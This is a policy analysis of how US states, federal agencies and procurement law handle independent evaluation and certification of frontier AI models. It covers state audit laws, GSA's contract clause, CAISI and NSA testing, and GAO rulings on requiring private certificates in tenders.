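States have found it hard to make third-party evaluation compulsory. New York's legislators removed it from the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. California's legislators added it to a similar law, SB 53, in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Illinois kept it, and in July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, StateScoop reports.

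Connecticut's approach is closer to Fathom's model. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multiyear pilot, and their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. On paper, this is a stronger incentive than California's, but the limit of five leaves little room for competition.

Virginia's General Assembly first ordered a study. Its *Chapter 426* told a legislative commission to report by November 1, 2026 on whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, a question other states have mostly postponed.

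The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would restore the outside check that was dropped from RAISE. Each large frontier developer would hire a verifier every year to report on whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The verifier would also look for conflicts between its findings and what the developer had told the public or the government about catastrophic risk. A purchasing officer would find this comparison particularly useful because sales material often includes such claims. The verifier, not the developer, would publish a summary of the report.

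| Measure | Status | Effect on developers | Who may verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Voluntary; an audit is relevant evidence in court | Any AI auditor; the state designates some as IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yearly audit for major frontier developers | An independent third party |
| Connecticut pilot | Law | A certificate helps in court | Up to five state-approved IVOs |
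| Virginia study | Report due November 2026 | None yet | Undecided |
| New York S. 10373 | Bill | Yearly verification for large frontier developers | Anyone financially independent of the developer; state-accredited verifiers only from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yearly audit for large developers; IVO reports every six months for very large ones | Unlicensed auditors for the first, federally licensed IVOs for the second |

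### Should evaluators need a licence?

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would not require evaluators to have a licence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists testing, auditing and embedded evaluators with access like an employee's among them.

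Licensing mainly protects people who cannot judge an evaluator. A developer that can hire any evaluator can look for a lenient one, and a purchasing officer who reads the report may not notice. A licence that the government can revoke also gives the evaluator something to lose. Anthropic has an interest in choosing its evaluators freely.

But licensing also has risks. Very few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them have ties to developers. If the under secretary read "independence from the AI industry" strictly, they might reject METR and license a less skilled firm with no such ties. An official who can revoke a licence over obsolete methods could also use that power against an evaluator whose findings were politically awkward. And under the FRONTIER Act, slow licensing would delay the whole IVO requirement, because the largest developers don't have to hire an IVO until a licensed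 one is available.

New York's bill offers a reasonable compromise. Until 2029, developers could hire any verifier with no financial stake in them, and the state would have until July 2028 to write accreditation rules. The state could learn from the early reports what good verifiers do before deciding whom to accredit. The main drawback is that the early reports would vary a lot in quality, so buyers would need to treat them cautiously.

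### Is it too early, and will the rules conflict?

The software industry never dropped its opposition to SB 813. BSA (2026), the trade group that also opposed GSA's contract clause, wrote to McNerney on August 25 that California was creating state-approved auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine. BSA argued that designating auditors early might favour methods that turn out to be poor. It preferred risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves.

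BSA also complained that an applicant needs no minimum experience, no accreditation and no independent validation of its methods. This complaint is slightly at odds with the first objection, since few auditors can have a long record in such a young field. Existing accreditation bodies could still provide some of the missing quality control. BSA is also right that a state designation may impress customers and courts whether or not the auditor deserves it.

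The letter's best point concerns lawsuits, where an audit counts as relevant if it follows an "identified" standard, but the law has no procedure for identifying one. Companies may also feel pressure to buy an audit in case a jury later asks why they didn't have one, which could make a voluntary scheme nearly compulsory. BSA asked for a clause stating that the lack of an audit is not in itself evidence of negligence. The final law has only a weaker provision, that failing to comply with a standard doesn't establish liability on its own.

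Both sides agree more about fragmentation than they seem to. BSA wants international standards, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones. McNerney responds that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to act, and Congress's record so far supports him. His office also points out that Newsom's own expert panel on AI made independent evaluation a main recommendation.

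SB 813 addresses duplication by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to let companies reuse audits they obtained under substantially similar requirements. If Illinois and New York did the same, one good audit might serve in all three states. The objection that the law is premature is also less serious than it would have been in 2025, because the final version only directs the agency to set criteria for auditors, and gives it more than a year to do so, rather than making those auditors' approval compulsory straight away.

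### Why designation doesn't bring a buyer

SB 813 does not require state agencies to buy only from developers that an IVO has assessed, or even to prefer them. An earlier version came closer, with a commission that would have kept up formal contacts with agencies "deploying or procuring" AI and supplied them with technical expertise and risk assessments, according to CalMatters. The commission's staff could have told purchasing offices which assessments to trust, but lawmakers later dropped it from the bill. California has separately tightened its oversight of AI vendors by executive order, but SB 813 gives IVOs no role in that process.

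The FRONTIER Act has no purchasing requirement either. It would give IVOs paying clients by requiring the largest developers to hire them, but there might be only a handful of such developers. A federal agency could still buy a model after the developer's IVO reported serious weaknesses, unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an order that prevented the purchase.

The bill would make state purchasing more important. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which would probably stop Illinois from enforcing its audit requirement. But it explicitly leaves states free to regulate their own procurement and use of AI. A state could therefore refuse to buy from frontier developers without a satisfactory IVO report, even if it could no longer require all of them to be audited. The largest developers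 would have these reports anyway, so the condition would cost bidders little.

The bill might slightly limit a federal agency's freedom to exclude bidders. It makes the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a model's deployment because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an agency cited such a risk to exclude a bidder, the developer might argue in court that the agency had bypassed this procedure. Requiring a favourable IVO report would be less open to that challenge, since the requirement applies to all bidders and doesn't depend on finding such a risk.

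A newly designated independent verification organization (IVO) in California would have the same start-up problem as a private certifier. Virginia could avoid this problem if it goes ahead with a licensing scheme for IVOs. The Virginia General Assembly asked whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency could run such a scheme. That agency also oversees the state's technology purchasing, so it could write the licence and the tender together.

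## How does a certificate become a condition of a government contract?

A certificate can become a condition of a government contract through a statute, an executive order that officials turn into purchasing rules, or the terms of a single tender. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, lists these three in descending order of formal authority and visibility. Legislators debate a statute in public, whereas a contracting officer (the official who signs an agency's contracts) can add a condition to one tender with very little publicity.

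General federal and California rules on buying AI have so far relied mostly on suppliers' own statements. Where the federal government wants an independent check, it mostly plans to carry it out itself.

### A statute

Tillipman's example of the first pathway is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. A blind employee, for example, needs web pages that work with screen-reading software. The law didn't regulate what companies sold to other buyers, but vendors who wanted federal business had to document that their products met the standard, and other public bodies and large companies began to demand the same documents. Vendors also found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions.

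Section 508 is encouraging for anyone who hopes that federal purchasing could change the whole AI market, but less so for certifiers. It created a valuable credential without giving an outside certifier control over it, because vendors usually document accessibility themselves by filling in a standard template. This works tolerably well because the technical criteria are public and a sceptical buyer can check many of them, such as whether images on a page have text descriptions. Few buyers could check a developer's claim that its model resists expert attackers, so an AI version of Section 508 would have a greater need for a third party.

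If Congress required certification by law, it would have to decide who may assess a model and what agencies should do if there are too few assessors. It has not passed such a law, and even the FRONTIER Act would not tie its verifiers' reports to purchasing. A statute would be harder to undo than an executive order, which a new president can withdraw in a day, because repealing a statute such as Section 508 takes an act of Congress.

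### An executive order turned into purchasing rules

The second pathway starts with an executive order from the president. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can then send agencies a memo on how to carry it out. Officials can also amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, or approve a "deviation" from it for one contract or a class of contracts. Agencies then write clauses, and contracting officers put them into tenders. Tillipman points out that interim guidance can take effect before the regulations change.

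President Trump's Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", has gone through most of these steps. OMB followed it in December 2025 with memo M-26-04. Under the memo, large language models that agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must write these "Unbiased AI Principles" into their contracts and collect vendor documents such as the acceptable-use policy and a model card.

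The Department of Energy then told its contracting officers to insert an AI clause in the relevant tenders and contracts. Tillipman reports that the department treats compliance with the principles as "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and that it may terminate the contract of a supplier who doesn't comply. These requirements came less than a year after the presidential order, without any new legislation.

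M-26-04 doesn't require an independent certificate or give a bidder any credit for having one. An agency could presumably accept a certificate as supporting evidence, but a vendor has little reason to buy one when its own documents are enough. Certifiers also have no agreed test of ideological neutrality, so two competent certifiers could give the same model different verdicts if they chose different political questions.

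The same pathway can be used more aggressively. Within days of a June 2026 executive order on frontier models, the president issued a memorandum to defence and intelligence agencies. According to Tillipman, the memorandum directs them to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. The directive also covers firms that work for the agencies only as subcontractors.

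### What GSA's clause asks for

GSA issued its clause for large language models as a class deviation. It took effect on October 19, 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier, and they may add it to existing contracts. GSA also planned to include it in a November update of the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies order from. Will reports that the clause will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation, which would involve another round of public comment.

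Under the clause, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. The final text mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", which had drawn many complaints. The contractor must also tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers worse. For a material violation of the clause, the deadline is 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

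A contractor could put an independent certificate in its compliance file alongside its subcontractors' attestations, but GSA neither requires nor rewards one. Instead, the government reserves the right to run its own automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety", unsolicited ideological content and any other factors it chooses. It can also suspend use of the model at any time. Will notes that the June draft had allowed a suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.

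Because the government can choose new factors after it signs the contract, no private certifier can promise a contractor that a model will pass. But the seven-day notice would be useful to a certification scheme, because GSA's contractors now have to report at least the changes that make a model materially worse.

### California's vendor attestations

In March 2026, California Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which directed state officials to recommend new "certifications" for AI vendors by July. These would be self-declarations in which vendors attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. Two bidders could make the same statement even if one had commissioned months of testing and the other had only written a policy.

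The order relies on vendors' own statements and does not require or reward third-party proof. Its recommendations don't bind any bidder until the state puts them into its contract terms. California could later let vendors support their statements with a report from an independent verification organisation designated under SB 813. But the rules for designating those organisations aren't due until January 2028, so the state could not rely on them for its first contracts.

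### The terms of a single tender

On the third pathway, an agency writes the condition into its own tender, as Odisha did with ISO 42001. It doesn't need a statute or a government-wide rule to do this. Tillipman describes two places where a US agency could reward or require participation in a government testing programme, and a certificate would fit in both.

A certificate can affect who wins a contract through the evaluation criteria, where it can be a pass/fail condition or earn points, or through the "responsibility" decision. Before awarding a US federal contract, the contracting officer must decide whether the bidder is able and fit to do the work. An officer who worries about a model's security could count an independent assessment in the bidder's favour, even if the tender never mentioned certificates. Bidders would find it hard to plan for this, because they might not know that the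 certificate mattered until one of them had lost.

### What are ten points worth?

Suppose an agency scores bids for a chatbot out of 100 (the numbers here are invented). A safety certificate earns 10 points, other technical merits earn up to 50, and price earns up to 40. The cheapest bidder gets all 40 price points, and each of the others gets 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price. Firm A has the certificate and Firm B doesn't. Their offers are otherwise equally good, and both plan to charge $1 million.

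At equal prices, Firm A wins by the 10 points its certificate earns. If Firm B cuts its price to a fraction p of Firm A's, it keeps its 40 price points while Firm A's fall to 40p. They tie when 40 − 40p = 10, which gives p = 0.75. So Firm B has to cut its price by 25 percent, to $750,000, to tie.

In general, the necessary cut is the certificate's points divided by the points for price:

| Points for price | Price cut that matches a 10-point certificate |
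|---|---|
| 60 | 17 percent |
| 40 | 25 percent |
| 20 | 50 percent |
| 10 | 100 percent |

In the last row, Firm B could tie only by bidding a price of zero. An agency that gives price very little weight can therefore turn a modest-looking scoring advantage into nearly a pass/fail condition, unless an uncertified bidder is clearly better on other technical merits.

The agency may also pay for the certificate through a higher contract price. If Firm B keeps its price at $1 million, Firm A can charge up to $1.33 million before it loses its lead, because 40 ÷ 1.33 is 30. The extra third could be worth paying if the certificate is good evidence that the chatbot won't mislead tenants about evictions, but if it shows only that the company holds regular meetings about risk, the agency would probably do better to spend the money on its own tests.

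Firm B now has to decide whether to get certified. Suppose the certificate costs $150,000 and would raise the firm's chance of winning from 30 to 50 percent, and the firm makes a 10 percent profit on its contracts. For a contract worth V, the certificate adds 0.2 × 0.1 × V, or 0.02V, to the firm's expected profit, so it pays for itself when V is more than $7.5 million. Firm B can't realistically cut its price by 25 percent instead, since it would lose money on the contract.

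A supplier can add up the value of all the tenders that reward the certificate while it is valid, so five contracts of $1.5 million each would also be enough. A small company that bids for only $1 million of such work should pay no more than $20,000 for the certificate. This is one reason a fixed-price certificate favours large suppliers, even if small ones build equally safe systems.

Once Firm B has the certificate too, the 10 points no longer give either firm an advantage, but a firm that gave up its certificate would fall behind. The agency could then make the certificate compulsory without losing either bidder. This is one way a scoring advantage can become a pass/fail condition, and by then few remaining bidders may have a reason to object.

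### How conditions reach the developer

If an integrator builds a chatbot on another company's model, the agency has a contract only with the integrator. A requirement about the model binds the model's developer only if the integrator passes it on in their own contract, which is called flow-down.

Sometimes the government requires contractors to pass a clause on to their subcontractors. Tillipman reports that the Department of Energy's clause passes to subcontractors at every tier, while GSA's passes only to those that handle government data. Even without such a requirement, the main contractor has a reason to pass on its obligations, because it can be liable if a supplier's failure makes the contractor's statements to the government false.

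That liability comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. The falsehood must also be material, meaning roughly that it could affect the government's decision to pay. The Department of Energy's statement that compliance with its AI principles is "material" therefore strengthens the government's case in a later lawsuit, though a court would still decide for itself whether compliance was material.

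Suppose an integrator bills $2 million for a chatbot and states that the model's guardrails meet the contract, but the developer had loosened them and the integrator had ignored two emails saying so. If a court decided that the chatbot was worthless to the agency, the integrator could owe $6 million plus penalties. If nobody had told the integrator and it had checked with reasonable care, it would probably owe nothing under this law, although it might still have broken the contract.

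An integrator in this position has good reason to want more than the developer's word. Tillipman expects contractors to write terms on incident reporting, cooperation with audits and the use of government data into their agreements with suppliers. A recent independent certificate would also help the integrator show that it had taken care. A market for certificates could therefore grow even if the rules require only self-declarations. However, an integrator that ignored a certifier's report full of warnings would be in a worse position than one that had never seen the report.

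Flow-down also depends on bargaining power. An integrator that buys $200,000 of model access a year can't easily make a developer with billions in revenue submit to an audit. If twenty integrators and a large cloud company all need the same certificate, the developer has a much stronger reason to get one. A requirement that many agencies share therefore affects developers more than a stricter one in a single tender.

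### The government as its own tester

Private certifiers compete for this role with a government body, CAISI. It and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have had agreements to evaluate OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tillipman.

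Under its March agreement with GSA, CAISI helps develop ways to measure performance, security and functionality in federal employees' work on the USAi platform. NIST also expects guidelines for assessing AI systems before agencies deploy them, and tools for measuring how well they work afterwards.

The agreement doesn't require agencies to buy only models that CAISI has tested, and it creates no certificate. But an agency choosing between two similar models would probably prefer the one with good results on GSA's platform. A developer would then have little reason to pay a private certifier for the same information, unless the certificate also helped it win customers outside the federal government.

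### The National Security Agency's classified label

The executive order of June 2026, number 14409, gave the decisive role to a different part of government. It concerns models that could be unusually useful for cyberattacks. Tillipman describes a process with several steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for a model's cyber capabilities.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on passes the threshold.
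3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model". The director can do this even if the developer never asked.
4. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and helps to choose those partners. They use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

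The order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing, a disclaimer that mattered a great deal to the technology industry. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due, reportedly after calls from technology leaders, including David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. When the president signed the order twelve days later, the period of government access had fallen from 90 days to 30.

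A developer can refuse to take part, but it may want federal business. Tillipman compares the likely path to that of FedRAMP, for cloud services, and CMMC, for defence contractors' cybersecurity, which both began as policy and became requirements. The order already links the label to distribution by directing the government's cybersecurity agency to help federal agencies, states and infrastructure operators obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

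The designation could mislead buyers. It is a warning about the model, but taking part in the process suggests that the developer is cooperative, and a purchasing officer could easily confuse the two. A model without the designation may have weak cyber capabilities, or NSA may not have assessed it. The designation also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that has it could still give tenants bad legal advice.

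### Where the framework stands

CBS News reported in September that the administration had finalised the framework in August but not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments.

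*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers have read the framework's rules, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A developer that knows the rules can plan its tests and release dates around them, while a smaller rival has to guess. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the rules to be published.

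Critics from different political camps also doubt that the system is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion in June. Its evidence was that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request.

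Anthropic has since made newer versions of Fable generally available, so such restrictions can be temporary. But these two cases are better evidence of compulsion than the text of the order, because they show what the government was willing to do within weeks of disclaiming a licensing regime. They also went well beyond purchasing, affecting customers who had no dealings with the government.

More changes may come soon. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study risks. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which could include who should test models.

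CAISI, meanwhile, has become weaker. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the order. An Associated Press report from November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that it was still not publishing and had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

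### The case for government testing

A government tester can use classified information. If intelligence agencies know that a foreign group is trying to break into water systems with a particular technique, the NSA can test whether a model helps with that technique. A private certifier without security clearance might never think to test for it, and a public standard couldn't include it.

Government testers also don't depend on fees from the developers they assess. A private certifier that fails an important client may lose next year's income, while CAISI gets the same budget whether a model passes or fails. The government can also assess a model against its developer's wishes, at least once the model is available, and officials can share their findings across agencies.

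But freedom from fees doesn't make the government independent of these developers, because it buys from them, has disputes with them and wants some of them to succeed. Earlier in 2026, a contract dispute with Anthropic led the government to designate the company a supply-chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology, although a court had temporarily blocked both measures by the time Tillipman wrote in June. If the government had then given Anthropic's next model a poor grade under a secret benchmark, outsiders could not have told whether the model deserved it.

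The reports about CAISI also point to the opposite danger. ABC News cites critics who fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the office more prominence and money. Both could be right, but even a better-funded tester would be a poor basis for purchasing decisions if its results depended on what the White House wanted at the time.

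### The case for accredited private assessors

Tillipman would divide the work. CAISI would publish a common method, and accredited private assessors would do much of the testing in secure facilities. NSA would supply secret threat information in a confidential annex but would not control the designation. A single institution with early access to every covered model would be an attractive target for spies and lobbyists, and dividing the work would also avoid that risk.

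Capacity is a strong argument for this plan. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including computing, that budget pays for 40 people, or about 1,800 working weeks. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about 28 person-weeks, so CAISI could do around 64 assessments of that size a year if its staff did nothing else. That might be enough for the few developers of frontier models.

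It wouldn't be enough for the systems that agencies build on those models. If agencies wanted 500 chatbots and other tools assessed each year, at ten person-weeks each, they would need about 110 full-time assessors. Congress could pay for a larger CAISI, as OpenAI has urged policymakers to do. But private firms can add staff when demand rises, and they already audit many of the companies that supply these tools.

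The other main argument is for making standards public. A developer that loses a contract can usually challenge the terms of the tender or the way the agency scored its bid, but probably not a classified benchmark. The June order gives it no enforceable right even to see its own assessment. If the standard were public, developers could prepare for it, courts could review whether the assessor had applied it properly, and researchers could criticise it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the related argument that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone.

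Developers could train their models to pass a fully public test, so Tillipman agrees that testers should keep the prompts, attack methods and detailed scoring rules secret. They can still publish what they measure, how much of it is too much, and how a developer can appeal. For instance, a public standard could state that a model must not help an amateur break into an industrial control system, while the assessor keeps the specific systems and attacks secret.

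Dividing the work this way seems better than leaving it all to either side, but it has problems. To use the annex, some private assessors would need security clearances, which can take many months. The assessors would also need to be accredited, and an office without a permanent leader isn't ready to start doing that. Developers would probably pay the assessors, which would bring back the conflict of interest that government testing avoids.

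GSA could start on a smaller scale without waiting for Congress or NSA. It could publish the factors it will use in its automated assessments under the new clause, and give credit in a few tenders for an accredited outside report on the same factors. Its own tests would then check the private assessors' work. If models with good reports kept failing those tests, contracting officers could stop giving points for the reports in the next round of tenders.

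## What limits does the law set on requiring a private certificate?

An agency takes little legal risk if it gives bidders a few points for an accredited report, but much more if it accepts only one named certifier's certificate. Suppose a federal housing agency puts this condition in the tender for its chatbot: "The model must hold an Alder Safe certificate when bids are due. No other evidence will be accepted." Alder, a private company invented for this example, wrote the Alder Safe standard and issues all the certificates.

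US and EU law both let agencies ask for private certificates. Most legal problems arise from the deadline for having one and from agencies refusing to consider other evidence.

### Restrictive conditions in US tenders

Federal agencies must normally buy through "full and open competition". Under the U.S. Code's *Planning and Solicitation* (2023), a tender may contain restrictive conditions only as far as the agency's needs require or another law allows. Where practicable, the agency must also describe what it wants by function or performance. The housing agency needs a chatbot that won't mislead tenants about evictions, and an Alder certificate is only one way of showing that a model meets that need.

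Congress added stricter rules for a "qualification requirement", which is a test or other demonstration of quality that a bidder must complete before the agency awards the contract. The Alder condition seems to fit this definition. Before enforcing such a requirement, the head of the agency must:

- justify in writing why the requirement is necessary and why bidders must meet it before the award
- tell bidders what they have to do to qualify, using the least restrictive standards that serve the purpose
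- estimate what the testing will cost them
- give any bidder who asks a prompt chance to qualify, normally at its own expense
- tell a bidder who fails exactly why.

Any outside tester the agency hires should, as far as possible, have nothing to gain from a shortage of qualified suppliers. The agency can't turn a bidder away just for being missing from the approved list if the bidder can show that it meets the standard, or will by the award date. In GAO's *Automated Power Systems, Inc* (1993), a case about flashers for navigation buoys, the low bidder, Nutel, was not on the approved list. The agency approved Nutel's flasher after testing, and an established supplier objected unsuccessfully.

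If fewer than two manufacturers qualify, the agency must keep advertising for more, and it may have to pay for a small company's tests. It must also re-examine the requirement within seven years, a long time for a test of AI models.

### One laboratory's label

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also rules on bidders' complaints about tenders. Its decisions are recommendations, but agencies nearly always follow them. Many of the most relevant rulings concern Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the private laboratory whose mark appears on electrical goods.

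In GAO's *Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1985), a veterans' hospital in Richmond, Virginia asked for motor controllers with a UL listing. The low bidder offered controllers approved by another laboratory. Westinghouse, which supplied the second-lowest bidder, wanted the hospital to reject the low bid. GAO dismissed the complaint because the low bidder had mentioned the missing listing only after the bids were opened. But it also criticised the UL requirement, citing its own rulings back to 1954, and wrote to the head of the Veterans Administration about it.

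GAO held that an agency may require a product to meet a laboratory's standard and may accept the laboratory's label as proof. But the lack of a label "should not automatically exclude" a product that meets the standard. By 2006, the department's own purchasing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations barred tenders from accepting only one laboratory's label where there was a choice of laboratories.

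TLC Systems later made the opposite complaint, that an Air Force base in Florida should have accepted only fire alarms approved by UL or Factory Mutual, another well-known laboratory. The Air Force was willing to accept approval from several other laboratories. GAO sided with the Air Force in *B-227842, B-227842.2* (1987) because no law required approval from those two laboratories, and insisting on it without allowing equivalents would have been improper.

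The housing agency's second sentence, "No other evidence will be accepted", therefore goes against decades of rulings.

### What counts as equivalent proof?

GAO has sometimes accepted fairly modest evidence in place of a label. In *Pem All Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1988), an Air Force base wanted UL-listed extinguishers for kitchen stoves that reacted within 90 seconds. The low bidder had a letter in which UL said its product met the requirements for listing. The letter turned out not to cover the reaction time, but the Air Force's own laboratory had measured it at under 60 seconds. GAO thought the contracting officer had acted reasonably.

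GAO went further in *Haz-Stor Company* (1993). The Food and Drug Administration had asked for storage buildings with a UL two-hour fire rating but accepted buildings without the UL label. The winning bidder had promised in its sales literature that they would "meet or exceed" UL's standards. GAO upheld the award because it understood the requirements for the rating to be public, so the agency could compare the buildings with them.

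This reasoning is harder to apply to AI. An inspector can compare a wall with a published fire standard, but if Alder keeps both its test questions and its pass marks secret, no other assessor can show that its own tests are equivalent. And if the agency accepted a developer's brochure, as the Food and Drug Administration did, it would again be relying on self-declaration.

A bidder also has to justify offering a different certificate from the one required. GAO's *Insight Technology Solutions, Inc* (2022) concerns a call centre for which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) required level 3 of CMMI, the same rating of company processes that Odisha uses. Insight argued that a different certificate, ISO/IEC 20000, covered the same areas and was more extensive. GAO rejected the argument because Insight hadn't shown how the ISO certificate met the agency's specific needs.

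### When a single certifier might survive

GAO has upheld a requirement for one laboratory's approval at least once. The Navy wanted a fire alarm in Oakland, California that would work with a computer system for dispatching fire crews, and it required Factory Mutual's approval of the combination. The Navy admitted that only two companies could qualify, and only one of them bid. A rival, G.H. Harlow, complained about the requirement.

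In *G.H. Harlow Company, Inc* (1994), GAO repeated that requiring a particular laboratory's seal is generally too restrictive. But it found it reasonable for the Navy to want independent proof, given the danger to staff. It also found that Harlow had not been harmed, because Harlow never showed that any other independent laboratory had tested a comparable combination.

Alder could benefit from this ruling if it were the first certifier of its kind. A developer could complain that the tender excluded equivalent certificates, but if none existed, the developer might lose as Harlow did. So the rule on equivalence protects bidders least when a certifier has no competitors. The developer could still rely on the duties that come with a qualification requirement, including a prompt chance to qualify. Wifcon, a website on federal contracting, collects rulings in which GAO gave agencies more freedom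 because national defence or human safety was at stake. The result would therefore also depend on how dangerous a bad chatbot could be.

Competition law does much more to keep a certificate open to newcomers than to stop agencies from requiring a useless one. GAO does not closely examine whether a certificate works. In the Insight case, ICE explained that level 3 companies are better at finding and fixing problems in their processes. The existing contract had required only level 1, but GAO found the explanation reasonable and did not ask for evidence that level 3 companies run better call centres. The housing agency would probably need a sensible explanation for wanting Alder's tests, but not proof that certified models cause less harm.

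### When must bidders have the certificate?

Insight won its case because ICE had required the certificate when companies submitted their proposals, although it needed the better processes only once the work began. Of the 38 companies that had expressed interest, 14 said they were certified at level 3. ICE had also raised the requirement from level 1 to level 3 only 12 days before the new deadline. GAO recommended that ICE accept the certificate at the time of award or performance, reopen the competition and pay Insight's costs.

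In GAO's *Phoenix Power Systems* (1981), a maker of electrical control panels objected to a Forest Service requirement that bidders prove they had a UL listing or an equivalent when bids were opened. The company was willing to get a listing before delivery, but not to spend $6,000 on fees and engineering just for the chance to bid. The Forest Service couldn't justify the early deadline, and GAO ruled for Phoenix. Phoenix still didn't get the contract, because the Forest Service had already awarded it to another company on grounds of urgency.

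An agency can lawfully require a certificate as early as the first proposal if it has a reason for the deadline. The Department of Homeland Security did this for IT contracts worth an estimated $10 billion, requiring bidders to submit an ISO certificate in quality management, supply-chain security or both. In *KPaul Properties, LLC* (2021), a GAO case, the department explained that it needed assurance that the equipment it bought had not been tampered with. It had announced the requirement in drafts from June 2020, ten months before the tender, and had changed the choice of certificates after companies told it which were easier to get. Only 5 of the 325 bidders had neither certificate. Bidders needed one certificate to pass and gained a scoring advantage if they had both.

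The housing agency would struggle to justify requiring the certificate by the day of the bid, because tenants won't use the chatbot until later. It would have a better case if it planned to let bidders try their models on real tenants' records before choosing a winner.

### Suppliers and changing regulations

Another limit applies if the model's developer is a subcontractor. For commercial products and services, the U.S. Code requires federal purchasing regulations to restrict the clauses that a main contractor must impose on its suppliers. Such a clause should be required by a law or executive order, or be consistent with standard commercial practice. Certification of AI models is hardly standard practice yet, so the agency might do better to describe the tested model it wants and let the main contractor find one.

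Officials are rewriting the regulations under these statutes. According to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), the first four of twelve proposed rules appeared in June, and together the twelve will revise the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation. The White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) says the government would have to review the rules, with public input, at least every four years. The clauses may change substantially, but only Congress can repeal the statutory limits on restrictive conditions and qualification requirements.

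### Standards written by consensus

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 also requires US agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Under OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, such a body must have an open process, balance different interests, follow due process, offer a way to appeal and make a serious attempt to resolve objections.

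A standard that Alder wrote in-house would not have come out of a process of this kind, as ISO/IEC 42001 did, even if it were technically better. The housing agency could still choose Alder's standard, but it should first consider ISO/IEC 42001 and record why that standard is unsuitable. One good reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's management and doesn't test the model.

The 1995 law applies to the standard rather than to the certifier. Even if Alder's standard met every condition for consensus, the agency would have no special right to require Alder as the assessor.

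### EU rules on labels

EU law deals with labels more directly, largely because of a dispute over a 2008 tender in which the Dutch province of North Holland invited bids to supply and manage coffee machines. The province asked for coffee and tea with the EKO label for organic food and the Max Havelaar label for fair trade, and gave points for other ingredients, such as sugar, that had those labels. The European Commission took the Netherlands to court.

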